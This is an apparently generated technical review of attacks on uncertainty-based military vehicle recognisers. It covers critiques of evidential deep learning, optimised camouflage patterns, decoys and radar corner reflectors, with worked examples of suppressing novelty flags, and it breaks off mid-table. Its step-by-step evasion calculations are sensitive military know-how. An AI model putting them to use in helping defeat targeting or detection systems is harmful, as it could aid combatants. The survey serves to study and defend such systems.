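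In Amini and colleagues' method, the epistemic variance of an estimate is σ²/υ, where σ² is the estimated noise variance and υ is the number of imaginary observations behind the estimate. If σ is 1 metre and υ is 1, the epistemic standard deviation is 1 metre. An attacker who raised υ to 25 would reduce it to 0.2 metres without changing the estimated distance. Amini and colleagues did not design their attack to do this.

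Even against label attacks, the rise in uncertainty depends on the network's training. Pandey and colleagues trained evidential networks on CIFAR-100 with different weights on the KL term, then attacked them with FGSM. Without the term, vacuity stayed low however strong the attack. Vacuity rose when the weight was larger, but the network became less accurate.

They trace the loss of accuracy to pictures for which the network produces no evidence. The loss gradient is zero for these pictures, so the network can't learn from them even with the correct label. In a small demonstration without the KL term, a network trained on four digits learned only two of them. The KL term can make this worse by pushing more training pictures towards zero evidence. With the KL term weighted at 1, one standard evidential network reached only 34.3% accuracy on CIFAR-100 and gave nearly equal probabilities for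 many test images. A vehicle recogniser with this problem would flag many vehicles of familiar types as uncertain.

Pandey and colleagues' remedy adds a term that increases evidence for the correct class when total evidence is low. It kept accuracy at about 70% with the same KL weight. In networks that had learned CIFAR-100 from five examples per class, it also raised the AUROC for detecting house numbers as unfamiliar from 0.633 to 0.882. That test used unperturbed images, so it provides little evidence about suppression attacks.

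The most recent of these claims is in *AEGIS* (Boughdiri, Msahli and Bifet, 2026), which describes a detector for attacked images. The detector makes ten altered copies of each picture, for example by flipping it or changing its brightness. It then measures how much an ordinary classifier's predictions and features vary between copies. An evidential network uses five such measurements to classify the picture as clean or as the product of one of five kinds of attack.

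On Tiny ImageNet, a public collection of small photographs, average entropy was 0.23 for clean images and between 1.12 and 1.45 for attacked ones. Replacing the evidential network with softmax lowered the detector's AUROC from 92.1% to 85.8%. The attackers had full knowledge of the classifier, but they were trying to cause misclassification, and Boughdiri and colleagues report no attack on the detector's own uncertainty. The detector's AUROC was still 86.5% on combinations of attacks that it had not been trained on, but those attacks were not designed to evade it either.

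The AEGIS score also differs from a novelty flag because its six classes are kinds of attack, not kinds of object. Low uncertainty may therefore mean only that the picture clearly has not been attacked, and an unaltered photograph of the air-defence vehicle could get that result.

The entropy figures also need caution. If they describe the six-way output, an average of 1.45 means the highest probability averaged no more than about 53%. Yet the paper reports 93% accuracy on those images and a calibration error (the typical gap between confidence and accuracy) of only 6.1%. These figures are inconsistent, so the entropy may come from another part of the system. The paper also reports that the evidential network was trained only on clean images, so it is unclear how the network learned to name five attacks.

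### Attacking the uncertainty itself

Kopetzki and colleagues ran PGD directly against differential entropy, which measures how widely a Dirichlet distribution spreads over the possible sets of class probabilities. They tested four kinds of network that output such a distribution:

- EvNet is Sensoy and colleagues' evidential network.
- PriorNet also trains on unfamiliar images, for which it learns to output a flat distribution. In this test, the unfamiliar training images came from CIFAR-100.
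- DDNet is the network that imitates an ensemble.
- PostNet estimates how densely the training data fill each part of feature space and bases its evidence on that density.

All four were trained on CIFAR-10 and then had to distinguish its images from attacked images of house numbers. The table gives the AUC-PR at each attack radius. Guessing would score about 28, and the lowest possible score is 15.4. The figures come from the 2020 version of the paper, which appeared at the ICML conference in 2021.

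| Network | No attack | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvNet | 80.3 | 58.2 | 46.5 | 34.6 | 28.0 | 23.9 | 21.0 |
| DDNet | 82.8 | 72.0 | 57.2 | 20.8 | 15.6 | 15.4 | 15.4 |
| PriorNet | 54.4 | 40.7 | 30.7 | 19.5 | 16.5 | 15.7 | 15.4 |
| PostNet | 81.8 | 60.5 | 40.7 | 23.3 | 21.8 | 19.8 | 18.1 |

At a radius of 0.5, EvNet was only slightly better than guessing, and the other three networks were already worse. PriorNet is the only network whose training penalises evidence on unfamiliar images, but it had the lowest score at every radius up to 0.5. The unfamiliar images in its training were photographs of objects, so it may have learned little from them about house numbers.

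DDNet did best at the two smallest radii, and EvNet did best at the larger ones, but EvNet's advantage might not be real. In Sensoy and colleagues' design, a final ReLU turns every negative raw score into zero evidence. If all the raw scores for an image are well below zero, a slight change to the pixels leaves the evidence at zero, so PGD has no gradient to follow. Pandey and colleagues found the same problem in training. If Kopetzki and colleagues' version of EvNet also used a ReLU, some house-number images may have kept their high uncertainty only because PGD had no gradient. An adaptive attacker would avoid this by attacking the raw scores before the ReLU.

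The opposite attack provides weak evidence that this happened. Kopetzki and colleagues also altered the familiar photographs to raise the models' uncertainty. These photographs normally start with plenty of evidence, so they have a usable gradient. EvNet's score fell to 15.6, almost the minimum. But PostNet's score also fell slightly further under this attack than under the other one, to 16.4, so raising uncertainty may be easier than lowering it, as it was for Arce and colleagues' Bayesian network.

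The same paper repeated the kind of test behind the earlier claims with a stronger attack. It used PGD to change the predicted labels of CIFAR-10 photographs, then checked whether differential entropy could distinguish the attacked versions from the originals. If the test had equal numbers of each, guessing would score 50. EvNet scored between 42.5 and 48.4 at every radius, so its uncertainty was generally slightly lower for the attacked images than for the originals. Sensoy and colleagues' finding therefore doesn't seem to hold when the attack takes many steps instead of one.

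PostNet shows the change more clearly, as its score rose to 66.9 at a radius of 0.2 and then fell to 31.2 at a radius of 4. This looks like the rise and fall in uncertainty that Ledda and colleagues observed as an attack moved images across a class boundary. Kopetzki and colleagues also found that PostNet and DDNet detected FGSM attacks better than PGD attacks.

### The exception on sensor data

One result seems to favour the density-based approach. Kopetzki and colleagues also trained the four networks on a table of readings from electric drives and held back some classes as unfamiliar data. Unlike pixel values, these readings have no minimum or maximum, so an attack can change them by as much as its radius allows.

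| Network | No attack | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvNet | 66.5 | 38.7 | 30.2 | 28.2 | 28.8 | 32.2 |
| DDNet | 31.7 | 27.1 | 26.7 | 26.8 | 26.9 | 27.3 |
| PriorNet | 32.3 | 26.7 | 26.6 | 27.0 | 30.4 | 36.8 |
| PostNet | 74.5 | 43.3 | 32.1 | 35.1 | 82.6 | 99.4 |

The scores fall no lower than about 26.5. By Boyd and colleagues' formula, that is the lowest possible score when about 44% of the inputs count as positive, so guessing would score about 44. PriorNet and DDNet scored worse than guessing even before the attack.

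PostNet's score fell sharply at small radii but reached 99.4 at a radius of 4. Kopetzki and colleagues suggest that density estimation works better on tabular data than on images. A reading moved a long way lands where there is almost no training data, so PostNet assigns it hardly any evidence.

This protects the flag only against an attacker who changes the input too much. Changes within a radius of 0.5 brought PostNet down to 32.1, so an attacker with the larger budget could stay within that radius and do at least as much damage. The 99.4 mostly reflects how poorly that PGD run searched, as with the one-step attacks on ensembles.

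Density estimation could still help against crude changes, such as a badly made decoy unlike anything in the training set. Kopetzki and colleagues then tested adversarial training and certificates on all four networks, and neither protected familiar and unfamiliar inputs equally well.

### Conflicting evidence

Vacuity doesn't measure conflict in the evidence. If the recogniser finds 18 units of evidence for the troop carrier and 18 for the howitzer, the vacuity is 0.10, although neither type has a probability above 0.48. Conflict-Aware Evidential Deep Learning (C-EDL), a method from 2025, is meant to account for such conflict. Boughdiri and colleagues include C-EDL in a comparison of detectors, but the comparison is only a checklist of features, with no attack results for C-EDL.

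A penalty for conflict within one output would raise the score of the vehicle with 18 units for each of two types. It would not change the score of a vehicle with 36 units for the troop carrier alone, which is the output a suppression attack aims for. A detector could instead look for conflict between the outputs for several altered copies of the picture, since a perturbation that works on the original may fail when the picture is flipped or blurred. This would make the attack harder, but an attacker who knows which alterations the detector uses can average the gradient over them, much as attackers of Bayesian networks average over random weights.

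### What the evidence measures

Researchers also dispute whether evidential scores measure epistemic uncertainty at all. In *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) find identifiability problems, meaning that the training data may not determine a unique answer.

One of the losses that Sensoy and colleagues considered illustrates the difficulty. For an image of true class y, it is

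ln S − ln α_y

which is the same as −ln p(y). Dirichlet parameters of (37, 1, 1, 1) and (74, 2, 2, 2) both give the true class a probability of 0.925, so the loss is 0.078 for both. But the vacuity is 0.10 for the first and 0.05 for the second. Before the KL penalty, this loss gives the network no reason to prefer either amount of evidence.

Jürgens and colleagues conclude that the resulting uncertainty is relative. An operator can use it to rank pictures, but a vacuity of 0.67 is not an absolute measure of the network's epistemic uncertainty.

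Epistemic uncertainty should disappear as training data accumulate, but Shen and Wornell (2024) show in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* that the uncertainty learned by a wide class of evidential methods remains even with infinite data. They argue that these methods are better understood as OOD detectors based on energy, a score computed from a network's raw outputs, and that when they work well in practice, they do so despite poor uncertainty estimates.

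The connection is easiest to see when the evidence is the exponential of the raw score z_k. The usual energy score for a classifier is

E = −ln [exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)]

and the vacuity is then

u = K / (K + e^−E)

The score u rises with E, so the two always rank pictures in the same order, and an attack that lowers one lowers the other. On this view, an evidential network is an ordinary classifier with a different training loss and a more sensible way to read its outputs, and there is little reason to expect it to resist suppression attacks better than other classifiers do.

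*Knowledge from Uncertainty in Evidential Deep Learning* (Davies, Cerutti and colleagues, 2023) hypothesises that the KL term ties epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty together. Its co-authors include Lance Kaplan of the Army Research Laboratory, who also co-wrote the original 2018 paper. If this is right, a blurred view that could be a tank or a howitzer may get the same high vacuity as the air-defence vehicle. The KL term penalises evidence for whichever type turns out to be wrong, so the network learns to give little evidence to either. This would matter more to analysts than to attackers, because an analyst who sees the flag couldn't tell whether to wait for a clearer picture or to suspect a new vehicle.

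*Uncertainty Estimation by Flexible Evidential Deep Learning* (2025) describes two proposed repairs, a variant that drops the variance term from the loss and another that adjusts for different levels of noise in the data. Shen and Wornell instead recommend adding uncertainty about the model itself, which they say improves the estimates but requires more computation. Their approach would give up part of the advantage of needing only a single pass, and it would bring back the kind of uncertainty that attackers have already suppressed in ensembles and Bayesian networks.

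## Paint, patterns and decoys seen by cameras

The attacks described so far changed the pixel values of a digital image after it was taken. The crew of an air-defence vehicle can't do that without breaking into the enemy's camera or software. The crew can only change the vehicle, and the light, the distance and the camera then affect what reaches the recogniser.

The evidence on physical changes comes mostly from simulations, model cars and printed patterns, though two studies used pictures of real military vehicles. All of these experiments measured whether systems missed objects, misnamed them or detected ones that weren't there. None tried to lower an uncertainty score. The worked examples are again invented.

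### What survives the camera

An attacker computes a digital perturbation for one picture, but paint has to work in every picture taken of the vehicle. A new viewpoint stretches the pattern and hides part of it. Distance blurs it, and sun or shadow changes its brightness. Mud or branches may cover some of it, and the paint never quite matches the colours the attacker calculated.

Faint patterns don't survive small changes in lighting or ink color. In the earlier greyscale example, shifting each of 10,000 pixels by 0.0052, little more than one brightness step, was enough to suppress the flag. Paint can change only the pixels that show the vehicle. If the vehicle fills half of the picture, each of its pixels has to shift by about 0.01, which is still less than three steps. A passing cloud or a slightly wrong shade of ink can easily change the brightness by more than that. If the crew controls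 only one panel that fills 2% of the picture, each pixel on it must shift by 0.26, or 66 steps, even in perfect conditions, and anyone looking at the panel would notice the change.

Distance removes most of the remaining detail. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, give a formula for a decal seen from above. If the decal has R printed dots along a side of s metres, and one image pixel covers g metres, the number of dots that fall within the width of a pixel is

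ρ = Rg / s

In one example, a 2-metre decal with 256 dots along each side is seen at 5.6 centimetres per pixel, so it covers about 36 by 36 pixels. The sensor averages about 7.2 dots along each side of a pixel, which reduces the decal's 65,536 dots to roughly 1,300 pixels. The attacker therefore has to use coarse blocks of colour, which people can see.

### Optimising over many views

Attackers deal with changing conditions by simulating them. In the standard method, Expectation over Transformation, software places the current pattern in many simulated pictures with different angles, distances and lighting. It then adjusts the pattern to reduce the average loss. If T is the pattern, v is one set of viewing conditions and R(T, v) is the resulting picture, the attacker solves

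minimise over T: average over v of L(R(T, v))

Most work on vehicles uses a detector, a network that finds objects in a wide picture and draws a box around each, and L measures how strongly it responds to the vehicle. A suppression attack would replace L with the uncertainty score u, but no physical test of this seems to have been published.

The pattern has to get stronger because different views require different changes. The calculation for ensembles gives a rough estimate of how much stronger if views of one panel replace the networks. If the gradients for any two views have a cosine similarity of 0.1, a pattern that works in 100 views needs an L2 budget about 3 times that for a single view. If the similarity is 0.01, it needs about 7 times as much.

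A low average can also hide a few views in which the attack fails. Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *R-PGA*, address this by minimising

τ ln [ exp(L_1/τ) + exp(L_2/τ) + … ]

where each L is the loss for one view and τ sets how strongly the worst views dominate. Suppose that one pattern has a loss of 1 in each of four views, and another has losses of 0, 0, 0 and 4. Both average 1. With τ = 1, the expression gives 2.4 for the first pattern and 4.1 for the second, so the software prefers the first.

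Views in which a pattern fails probably matter even more to someone trying to suppress a novelty flag, because a drone sends many pictures of the same vehicle and a single flagged one could be enough to bring in an analyst. If the pattern suppressed the flag in 90% of views, and the views were independent, the chance of suppressing it in ten views in a row would be only 35%. Neighbouring video frames are far from independent, so the real figure would be higher.

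*APRICOT* (Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2019) describes a trade-off between robustness and what it calls blatancy, meaning that patterns robust enough for the real world are usually easier to see. The team at MITRE, a US research organisation, optimised 60 printed patches to make three detectors report everyday objects that were not there, such as an apple or a person. Twenty volunteers took 1,011 photographs of the patches in public places. The most successful patches made the detector they were designed for report the intended object 50% of the time when pasted into digital images, but only 17% of the time in the photographs. The rate for false objects of any kind fell from 89% to 43%.

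Some of that drop may come from the patches' size rather than from printing and photography. Larger patches worked better, and the digital ones covered 5% to 25% of the image, while the photographed ones usually covered about 2%.

Braunegg and colleagues counted only detections with a confidence above 0.30. The false detections caused by patches had a similar spread of confidence to the rest, so a higher threshold would not have separated them. Other methods could flag patches as anomalies, and Bayesian uncertainty was among the methods they tried. But they had designed the patches to produce a label, not to look familiar, so the result is weak evidence of how these methods would perform against an adversary who adapts to them.

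### Model cars and printed decals

Lou and colleagues designed a pattern to cover the whole surface of a car so that YOLOv3, a detector from 2018, would miss it. They developed the pattern using simulated views with realistic materials and lighting, then tested it on a 1:24 scale model, taking about 1,200 photographs from all sides under strong, normal and low light.

YOLOv3's average precision (AP) was 0.913 on the plain model and 0.284 on the patterned one. AP is the area under the precision-recall curve for the detector's boxes when ranked by confidence, and a box counts as correct if it overlaps the true one by at least half. The pattern worked best in normal light (AP 0.185) and worst in low light (0.364). Light mattered much more for a rival pattern called GCAC, where AP was 0.235 in normal light and 0.815 in low light.

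These are large effects, but the conditions favoured the attacker. The camera was 20 to 50 centimetres from the model car, equivalent to about 5 to 12 metres from a real one. A drone looking for vehicles would normally be much farther away. The attacker also had full access to YOLOv3. In simulation, the pattern reduced YOLOv3's AP from 0.525 to 0.023, but it had less effect on two stronger detectors. DINO's AP fell from 0.899 to 0.742 and GLIP's from 0.939 to 0.675.

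Scale models are common in this research. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) also used 1:24 scale cars, and *CNCA* (2024) used 1:12 scale cars. Testing a printed sticker on a clean toy leaves out most of the dirt, wear and viewing distance that paint on a real vehicle would face.

Attacks tested from overhead have been less successful. Shrestha and colleagues first used simulation to compare decals that differed only in their available colours, which were either an idealised range or a set measured from a printer. They expressed every success rate relative to a control decal of the same size. The printer's colours made the attack stronger against three of six networks that label individual pixels, but weaker against two of four detectors. No detector's success rate rose more than 0.026 above the control.

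Shrestha and colleagues found that most of the apparent success against detectors came from having an object on the vehicle, whatever its pattern. Without an unoptimised object as a control, an experimenter could easily mistake the effect of covering part of a roof for the effect of an optimised design.

The printed decals had no detectable effect when photographed. But the test was small and could show only that their true success rate was probably below 0.133. The success rate in simulation was 0.121, so the printed decals might have worked just as well.

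In *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022), printed patches were "entirely ineffective" in desert scenes. Shrestha and colleagues cite other work with cars in which physical patches did fool an overhead detector. *Texture- and Shape-based Adversarial Attacks for Overhead Image Vehicle Detection* (2024) reports that unconstrained textures were highly effective but that textures practical to apply were less so, which helps to explain the mixed results.

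An operator can't tell from any of this what would happen to an uncertainty score. Average precision (AP) falls when a detector misses a car, but also when it finds the car with low confidence and ranks it below false alarms. A novelty flag can't catch a car the detector missed, though it might catch one detected with low confidence.

### Vehicles that never reach the classifier

In many systems, a detector searches the whole scene, draws a box around each possible object and passes the box to a classifier. A vehicle without a box gets no uncertainty score, so it can't be flagged as uncertain. A single network may do both jobs, but it still usually discards boxes with a low score for containing an object.

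The chance of a warning is therefore the chance of detection multiplied by the chance of a flag after detection. If the detector finds 95% of unfamiliar vehicles and the classifier flags 80% of those, analysts receive warnings for 76% of the vehicles. Suppose new camouflage cuts detection to 30%, but the vehicles still detected look so odd that the classifier flags 95% of them. Analysts now receive warnings for 28.5% of the vehicles. Engineers who test the flag only on detected vehicles would see it improve and miss the drop in warnings.

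In 2024, van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf of TNO, the Dutch applied research organisation, showed how completely detection can fail on military imagery in *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type*. They used a public set of videos of seven military vehicles, a pickup truck and an SUV, filmed in visible light by day and in mid-wave infrared by day and night. They trained the YOLOv3 detector on these vehicles, then optimised one faint pattern to make it detect nothing. The pattern covered the entire frame and changed each pixel by at most 8/255.

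This attack was digital, so it doesn't show whether a painted pattern would work. An attacker would need access to the camera or its output stream, and a copy of the detector to design the pattern. Van Lier and colleagues consider such access unlikely, given the security around military systems, but say its effects could be severe.

A pattern optimised only on infrared video from 1,500 metres also worked at all the other distances tested, from 1,000 to 4,500 metres. Mean average precision across vehicle types fell from 0.55 to 0.07. Random noise of the same strength left it at 0.55, consistent with the earlier calculation that noise mostly cancels out. The paper's abstract gives a median reduction above 95% for this test, but the median of the figures in its table is 90%.

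Another pattern, optimised only on an infantry fighting vehicle and the SUV, also hid vehicles it had not been designed for. AP fell from 0.71 to 0.02 in daytime infrared for the ZSU-23-4, a Soviet air-defence vehicle, and from 0.79 to zero for the T-72 tank.

Changing the camera weakened the attack. The table shows the average reduction in average precision (AP) when van Lier and colleagues took a pattern built for one kind of video and applied it to another.

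| Pattern built for | Infrared, day | Infrared, night | Visible light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrared, day | 97% | 39% | 29% |
| Infrared, night | 42% | 87% | 18% |
| Visible light | 7% | 2% | 75% |

Each kind of video had its own detector, so the table can't separate the effect of the camera from the effect of the detector. Either way, the practical result is the same for an attacker who has only one of the detectors.

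Although van Lier and colleagues did not measure uncertainty, their attack resembles one by Ledda and colleagues that lowered uncertainty by pushing every pixel of a picture towards "background". A detector that confidently reports an empty field is wrong if a target is there, but most systems do not give empty fields a novelty score.

### Nets and branches on real vehicles

Ordinary camouflage can cause a different failure, in which the detector finds the vehicle but misidentifies it. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, tested this with photographs of real vehicles under foliage, netting and multi-spectral covers, which are designed to hide a vehicle from several kinds of sensor. This work, mostly from TNO, is the closest of these experiments to field conditions because nobody had optimised the covers against a neural network.

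Researchers trained GroundingDINO, a modern detector, on 360 photographs of uncamouflaged vehicles of 15 types. Camouflaged test photographs were available for only seven types, including the Leopard 2 tank and the PzH 2000 howitzer. For these seven types, mean average precision (AP) fell from 86.6 without camouflage to 56.8 with it, on a scale of 100. It was 54.1 for foliage, 60.4 for netting and 75.4 for multi-spectral covers.

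Most of the photographs were ground-level close-ups, and the vehicles were generally still easy to see. Stein and colleagues therefore say the main difficulty was telling similar vehicles apart, since six of the seven types have a hull, tracks, a turret and a barrel. Foliage and netting break up the outline, while multi-spectral covers mostly change the surface and leave the shape visible.

These vehicles would have reached a classifier, so a novelty flag could have caught the mistakes. Stein and colleagues did not compute an uncertainty score, and it is hard to predict whether a net would have raised or lowered it. A net makes a familiar howitzer look strange, which should raise the score. But a net over an air-defence vehicle might also hide the features that distinguish it from a troop carrier, which could lower the score without any optimisation.

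Stein and colleagues then used image-editing AI to add artificial camouflage to the training photographs. The best version raised mean AP on camouflaged vehicles from 56.8 to 69.9 and barely changed it on uncamouflaged ones. Simply drawing black bars across the pictures raised mean AP on camouflaged vehicles to 62.6, so training on partly covered vehicles accounted for much of the benefit.

This remedy may make a novelty flag less reliable. A recogniser that has learned to accept netted howitzers and tanks treats more kinds of picture as familiar, possibly including some netted vehicles of unknown types. Engineers would have to test for this with unfamiliar vehicles under the same netting.

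### The striped Russian trucks

Pictures of Russian military trucks with bold white patterns appeared on social media around the end of May 2026. *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) describes Ural and KAMAZ trucks in two designs, one with zebra-like stripes and one with swirling, leaf-like shapes. Both patterns covered most of the truck's exterior, including the wheels. Ukraine was then using drones, some with AI assistance, to attack supply vehicles up to 200 kilometres behind the front.

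Todd Humphreys, an aerospace and AI expert at the University of Texas at Austin, told the broadcaster RFE/RL that the paint "pushes the vehicles 'out of distribution'", because they no longer look like the classifier's training images. In *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026), published by his laboratory, RNL, he says that an AI processing an image of such a truck "may not realize what it is looking at".

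If Humphreys is right, the paint should raise the uncertainty score or prevent detection, so it isn't a suppression attack. The stripes could still accidentally cause a confident misidentification, but no public account suggests that the painters intended this or optimised the pattern against any network.

Whether a high score protects the truck depends on how the drone responds to it. Newdick suggests that a distorted truck might fail to meet the threshold for an attack. A drone that ignored uncertain objects would then fly past, but one that referred them to a person would expose the truck, because a human can easily recognise it and the stripes make it more conspicuous. A spokesperson for Brave1, a Ukrainian defence innovation initiative, told RFE/RL that a human always authorises strikes. If so, the paint can help the truck only during the automated search, before anyone looks at the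 picture.

No one appears to have published a measurement of how the stripes affect a detector. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's Military Academy told RFE/RL that patterns missing from a drone's database would certainly affect its performance, but he gave no figure. UNITED24 Media quotes a Ukrainian officer as saying the paint will not prevent his side from burning the trucks. Both men may be right, since the paint could worsen a detector's performance and still save few trucks.

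Two experiments weakly suggest that stripes alone may not hide a truck from a detector. In *Making an Invisibility Cloak* (2019), researchers held up an optimised poster that hid people from a detector. The same poster performed poorly upside down, even though its colours and shapes were unchanged, so a bold pattern alone was not enough. Among the covers tested by Stein and colleagues, the type that changed the vehicle's surface but kept its shape lowered mean AP the least, by about 11 points. Stripes also leave a truck's shape intact. However, neither experiment tested stripes on trucks, and the detectors on small drones may be weaker than GroundingDINO.

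The paint may not stay useful for long. Humphreys expects that engineers would have to retrain a classifier on thousands of images of painted vehicles, after which the Russians could change the pattern and start the cycle again. Stein and colleagues' results suggest that retraining could be quicker, because they improved their detector with about a thousand edited pictures and no photographs of camouflaged vehicles. The method failed for multi-spectral covers, which their image editor couldn't draw, but zebra stripes should be much easier to describe to it.

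Retraining is also risky because civilian trucks use the same roads. An expert quoted in Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* warns that a system trained too aggressively on one pattern might react to a logo on a civilian vehicle or a design on a building. Brave1's spokesperson said Russia keeps testing new camouflage and Ukraine keeps adapting, but would not give details.

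The stripes may also do little against infrared cameras. According to RUSI's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), the stripes' effect depends partly on how drones combine ordinary and thermal cameras, and on whether the paint reduces the truck's heat signature.

In 2023, Russia placed tyres on the wings of parked aircraft. As with the trucks, the aim was to make a familiar object look unfamiliar. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that many computer vision models have difficulty recognising a plane with tyres on top.

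### Decoys

A decoy builder makes something unfamiliar, such as fabric over a frame, look like a familiar target. The builder wants the same result as a suppression attacker but needs only a good replica of the real object, not a gradient or a copy of the network.

Decoys have an advantage over optimised patterns, which may fail on networks other than the one they were designed to exploit, as Lou and colleagues' pattern did on DINO and GLIP. A good copy of a tank should work on any network that recognises tanks, including one trained after the decoy was built.

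Blur destroys fine adversarial patterns, but it helps a decoy by hiding signs that it is fake. Suppose an inflatable tank is 7 metres long and has a visible seam 10 centimetres wide. At 5.6 centimetres per pixel, the tank is 125 pixels long and the seam is nearly two pixels wide, so a recogniser might detect it. At 50 centimetres per pixel, the tank is 14 pixels long and the seam covers a fifth of one pixel. The recogniser could therefore flag the decoy when a drone is close but mistake it for a real tank from farther away.

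Russia has used decoys widely in the war in Ukraine. Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, describes unarmed Gerbera and Parodiya drones, made of foam and wood, that fly alongside armed drones and carry a device that makes them look similar to the armed ones on radar. He cites media reports that decoys have made up half of some swarms. The decoys cost less than $10,000 each, while a Western interceptor missile costs several hundred thousand dollars or more. RFE/RL reports that Russia has also painted outlines of aircraft and submarines at its bases to draw missiles onto empty concrete. Trevithick (2026) reports in *Drones Are Creating New Opportunities For The U.S. Army* that the US Army's new concept of operations makes deception a primary task for uncrewed platforms.

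These examples show that armies use decoys and that defenders sometimes fire expensive missiles at them, but not that a neural network gave a decoy a low uncertainty score. Maurin, who fought in Ukraine and founded a company that develops decoys, argues that deception should now target automated classifiers as well as commanders. He describes the effect on classifiers as his proposal, not an observed result.

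Braunegg and colleagues' patches are loosely comparable to decoys because they made detectors report objects that were not there. But a patch that makes a detector report a person looks nothing like a person, and it depends on knowledge of a network, so its success rate can't be used to estimate how well an inflatable tank would work as a decoy.

Maurin expects a decoy to work best when the enemy first meets it, because a system trained on confirmed examples can learn to label the fake. The system can learn this only if decoys look different from real targets. Suppose engineers add a "decoy tank" class, but at the usual distance the decoys and real tanks look identical and are equally common. The best the network can do is give each class 50%. This uncertainty is aleatoric, but if the flag responds to total uncertainty, it will mark the real tanks as well as the decoys, and analysts will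 have to tell them apart by other means.

### Familiar to one sensor, strange to another

Whether a decoy is in-distribution depends on the sensor, because each recogniser is trained on its own kind of image. An inflatable tank with the right shape and colour may fall well within the training data for an ordinary camera. In infrared, a tank that has been driving has a hot engine and exhaust, while the inflatable may be warmed only by the sun and air. The ordinary camera's recogniser might give the decoy an uncertainty score of 0.1, and the infrared one might give it 0.7. With a threshold of 0.3, only the infrared recogniser would flag the decoy.

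The Russian drones show the same dependence. Their radar device strengthens the echo but doesn't make the drone look more convincing to a camera. The aircraft painted on concrete can fool only a sensor that forms an image. It should be most convincing from directly above, since a flat outline casts no shadow and doesn't appear to change shape the way a real aircraft does when the camera moves to the side.

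A builder who wants to fool several sensors has to copy the target's appearance to each of them, which costs more and leaves more room for mistakes, so cross-checking between sensors can serve as a defence. But a real tank that has stood all night with its engine off may look as strange to an infrared recogniser as an inflatable decoy does, so disagreement between sensors does not prove that the object is a decoy.

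## Radar targets and added reflectors

Researchers have tested an uncertainty score against adversarial attacks on recorded radar images of real military vehicles. The attacks were only simulated, and they were designed to change the vehicle's label, not to lower the score. No one seems to have published an attack that suppresses uncertainty in a radar target recogniser. The nearest equivalent used simulated radio signals.

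### How radar forms an image

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) illuminates the scene with its own microwave pulses, so it works at night and through cloud and smoke. An aircraft or satellite records the echoes at successive positions as it flies past and combines them as if one very long antenna had received them all.

The radar calculates an object's distance from the delay of its echo, which is 2r/c seconds for an object r metres away, where c is the speed of light. It can separate two objects if their distances differ by at least about c/(2B), where B is the width of the pulse's frequency range. For the radar behind most of this research, B is 591 MHz, so the minimum separation is about 25 centimetres. The radar finds an object's position along the flight path from how the echo's phase changes as the aircraft moves. Each pixel in the image shows how much energy a patch of ground about 30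 centimetres across reflected back to the antenna.

Most of a vehicle sends back very little. Flat armour acts like a mirror to 3-centimetre waves and reflects them away from the aircraft unless it faces the aircraft squarely. Where two or three surfaces meet at right angles, though, the wave bounces between them and returns the way it came. Peng, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition*, use a standard model that treats a vehicle's return as a sum of separate echoes:

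E = E_1 + E_2 + … + E_N

Each echo from a vehicle has its own strength, position and shape, and a few of them usually supply most of the energy. A recogniser's input therefore contains a handful of bright spots, which change as the vehicle turns.

A corner reflector uses the same effect. It consists of three metal plates that meet like the inside corner of a box. If the plates are squares of side a and the wavelength is λ, the standard formula for its peak radar cross-section is

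12πa⁴ / λ²

At a wavelength of 3.1 centimetres, a reflector with 30-centimetre plates has a radar cross-section of about 310 square metres, the same as that of a metal sphere 20 metres across. Doubling the side length of the plates makes the return 16 times as strong.

### Why reflectors are possible and pixel changes are not

An attacker would have to break into the radar system to change single pixels, because the system generates the image internally. From outside, a vehicle's crew can only add, remove or alter echoes. Each echo spreads over several pixels in a pattern that depends on the radar, so the crew can't brighten one pixel and darken its neighbour at will. Peng and colleagues add that very faint perturbations are sensitive to random noise and the filters radar operators apply.

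Using a reflector to cancel a vehicle's existing echo is no easier. Moving the reflector 8 millimetres towards the radar shortens the round trip by half a wavelength, which can turn an echo that adds to the vehicle's own into one that cancels it. A crew that doesn't know the aircraft's path can't place a reflector that precisely.

Adding a bright spot is much simpler, because reflectors are cheap and need no power. Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025) point out in *SAIPAS* that reflectors needn't be subtle either, because people find radar images hard to interpret. An analyst is less likely to notice an extra bright spot than a strange pattern painted on a truck.

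In simulation, Peng and colleagues caused eight networks to misclassify targets 53.7% of the time with one added reflector, 77.1% with two and 87.2% with three. One network classified a rocket launcher as a tank with 97.43% confidence, so a flag based on softmax confidence would probably have missed the error.

Some of those reflectors would not work in the field because the search could place them in the vehicle's radar shadow. Radar pulses don't reach this area behind the vehicle, so a reflector there would return almost nothing. *Realistic Scatterer Based Adversarial Attacks on SAR Image Classifiers* (Ye, Kannan and colleagues, 2023) therefore introduced the On-Target Scatterer Attack (OTSA), which keeps every reflector on the vehicle.

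### A Bayesian network as an alarm

A year later, most of the same team, from the University of Southern California and the US Army Research Laboratory, tried to detect OTSA. In *Uncertainty-Aware SAR ATR*, Ye, Kannan and colleagues (2024) trained three Bayesian networks on MSTAR, a public collection of radar images that two US military research agencies produced in the 1990s. It covers ten types of vehicle, with 2,747 images for training and 2,425 for testing. They scored images by mutual information and treated a high score as a sign of an attack.

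The attacks badly damaged accuracy, as the table shows.

| Added reflectors | AConvNet | AlexNet | LConvNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.3% | 97.1% | 98.4% |
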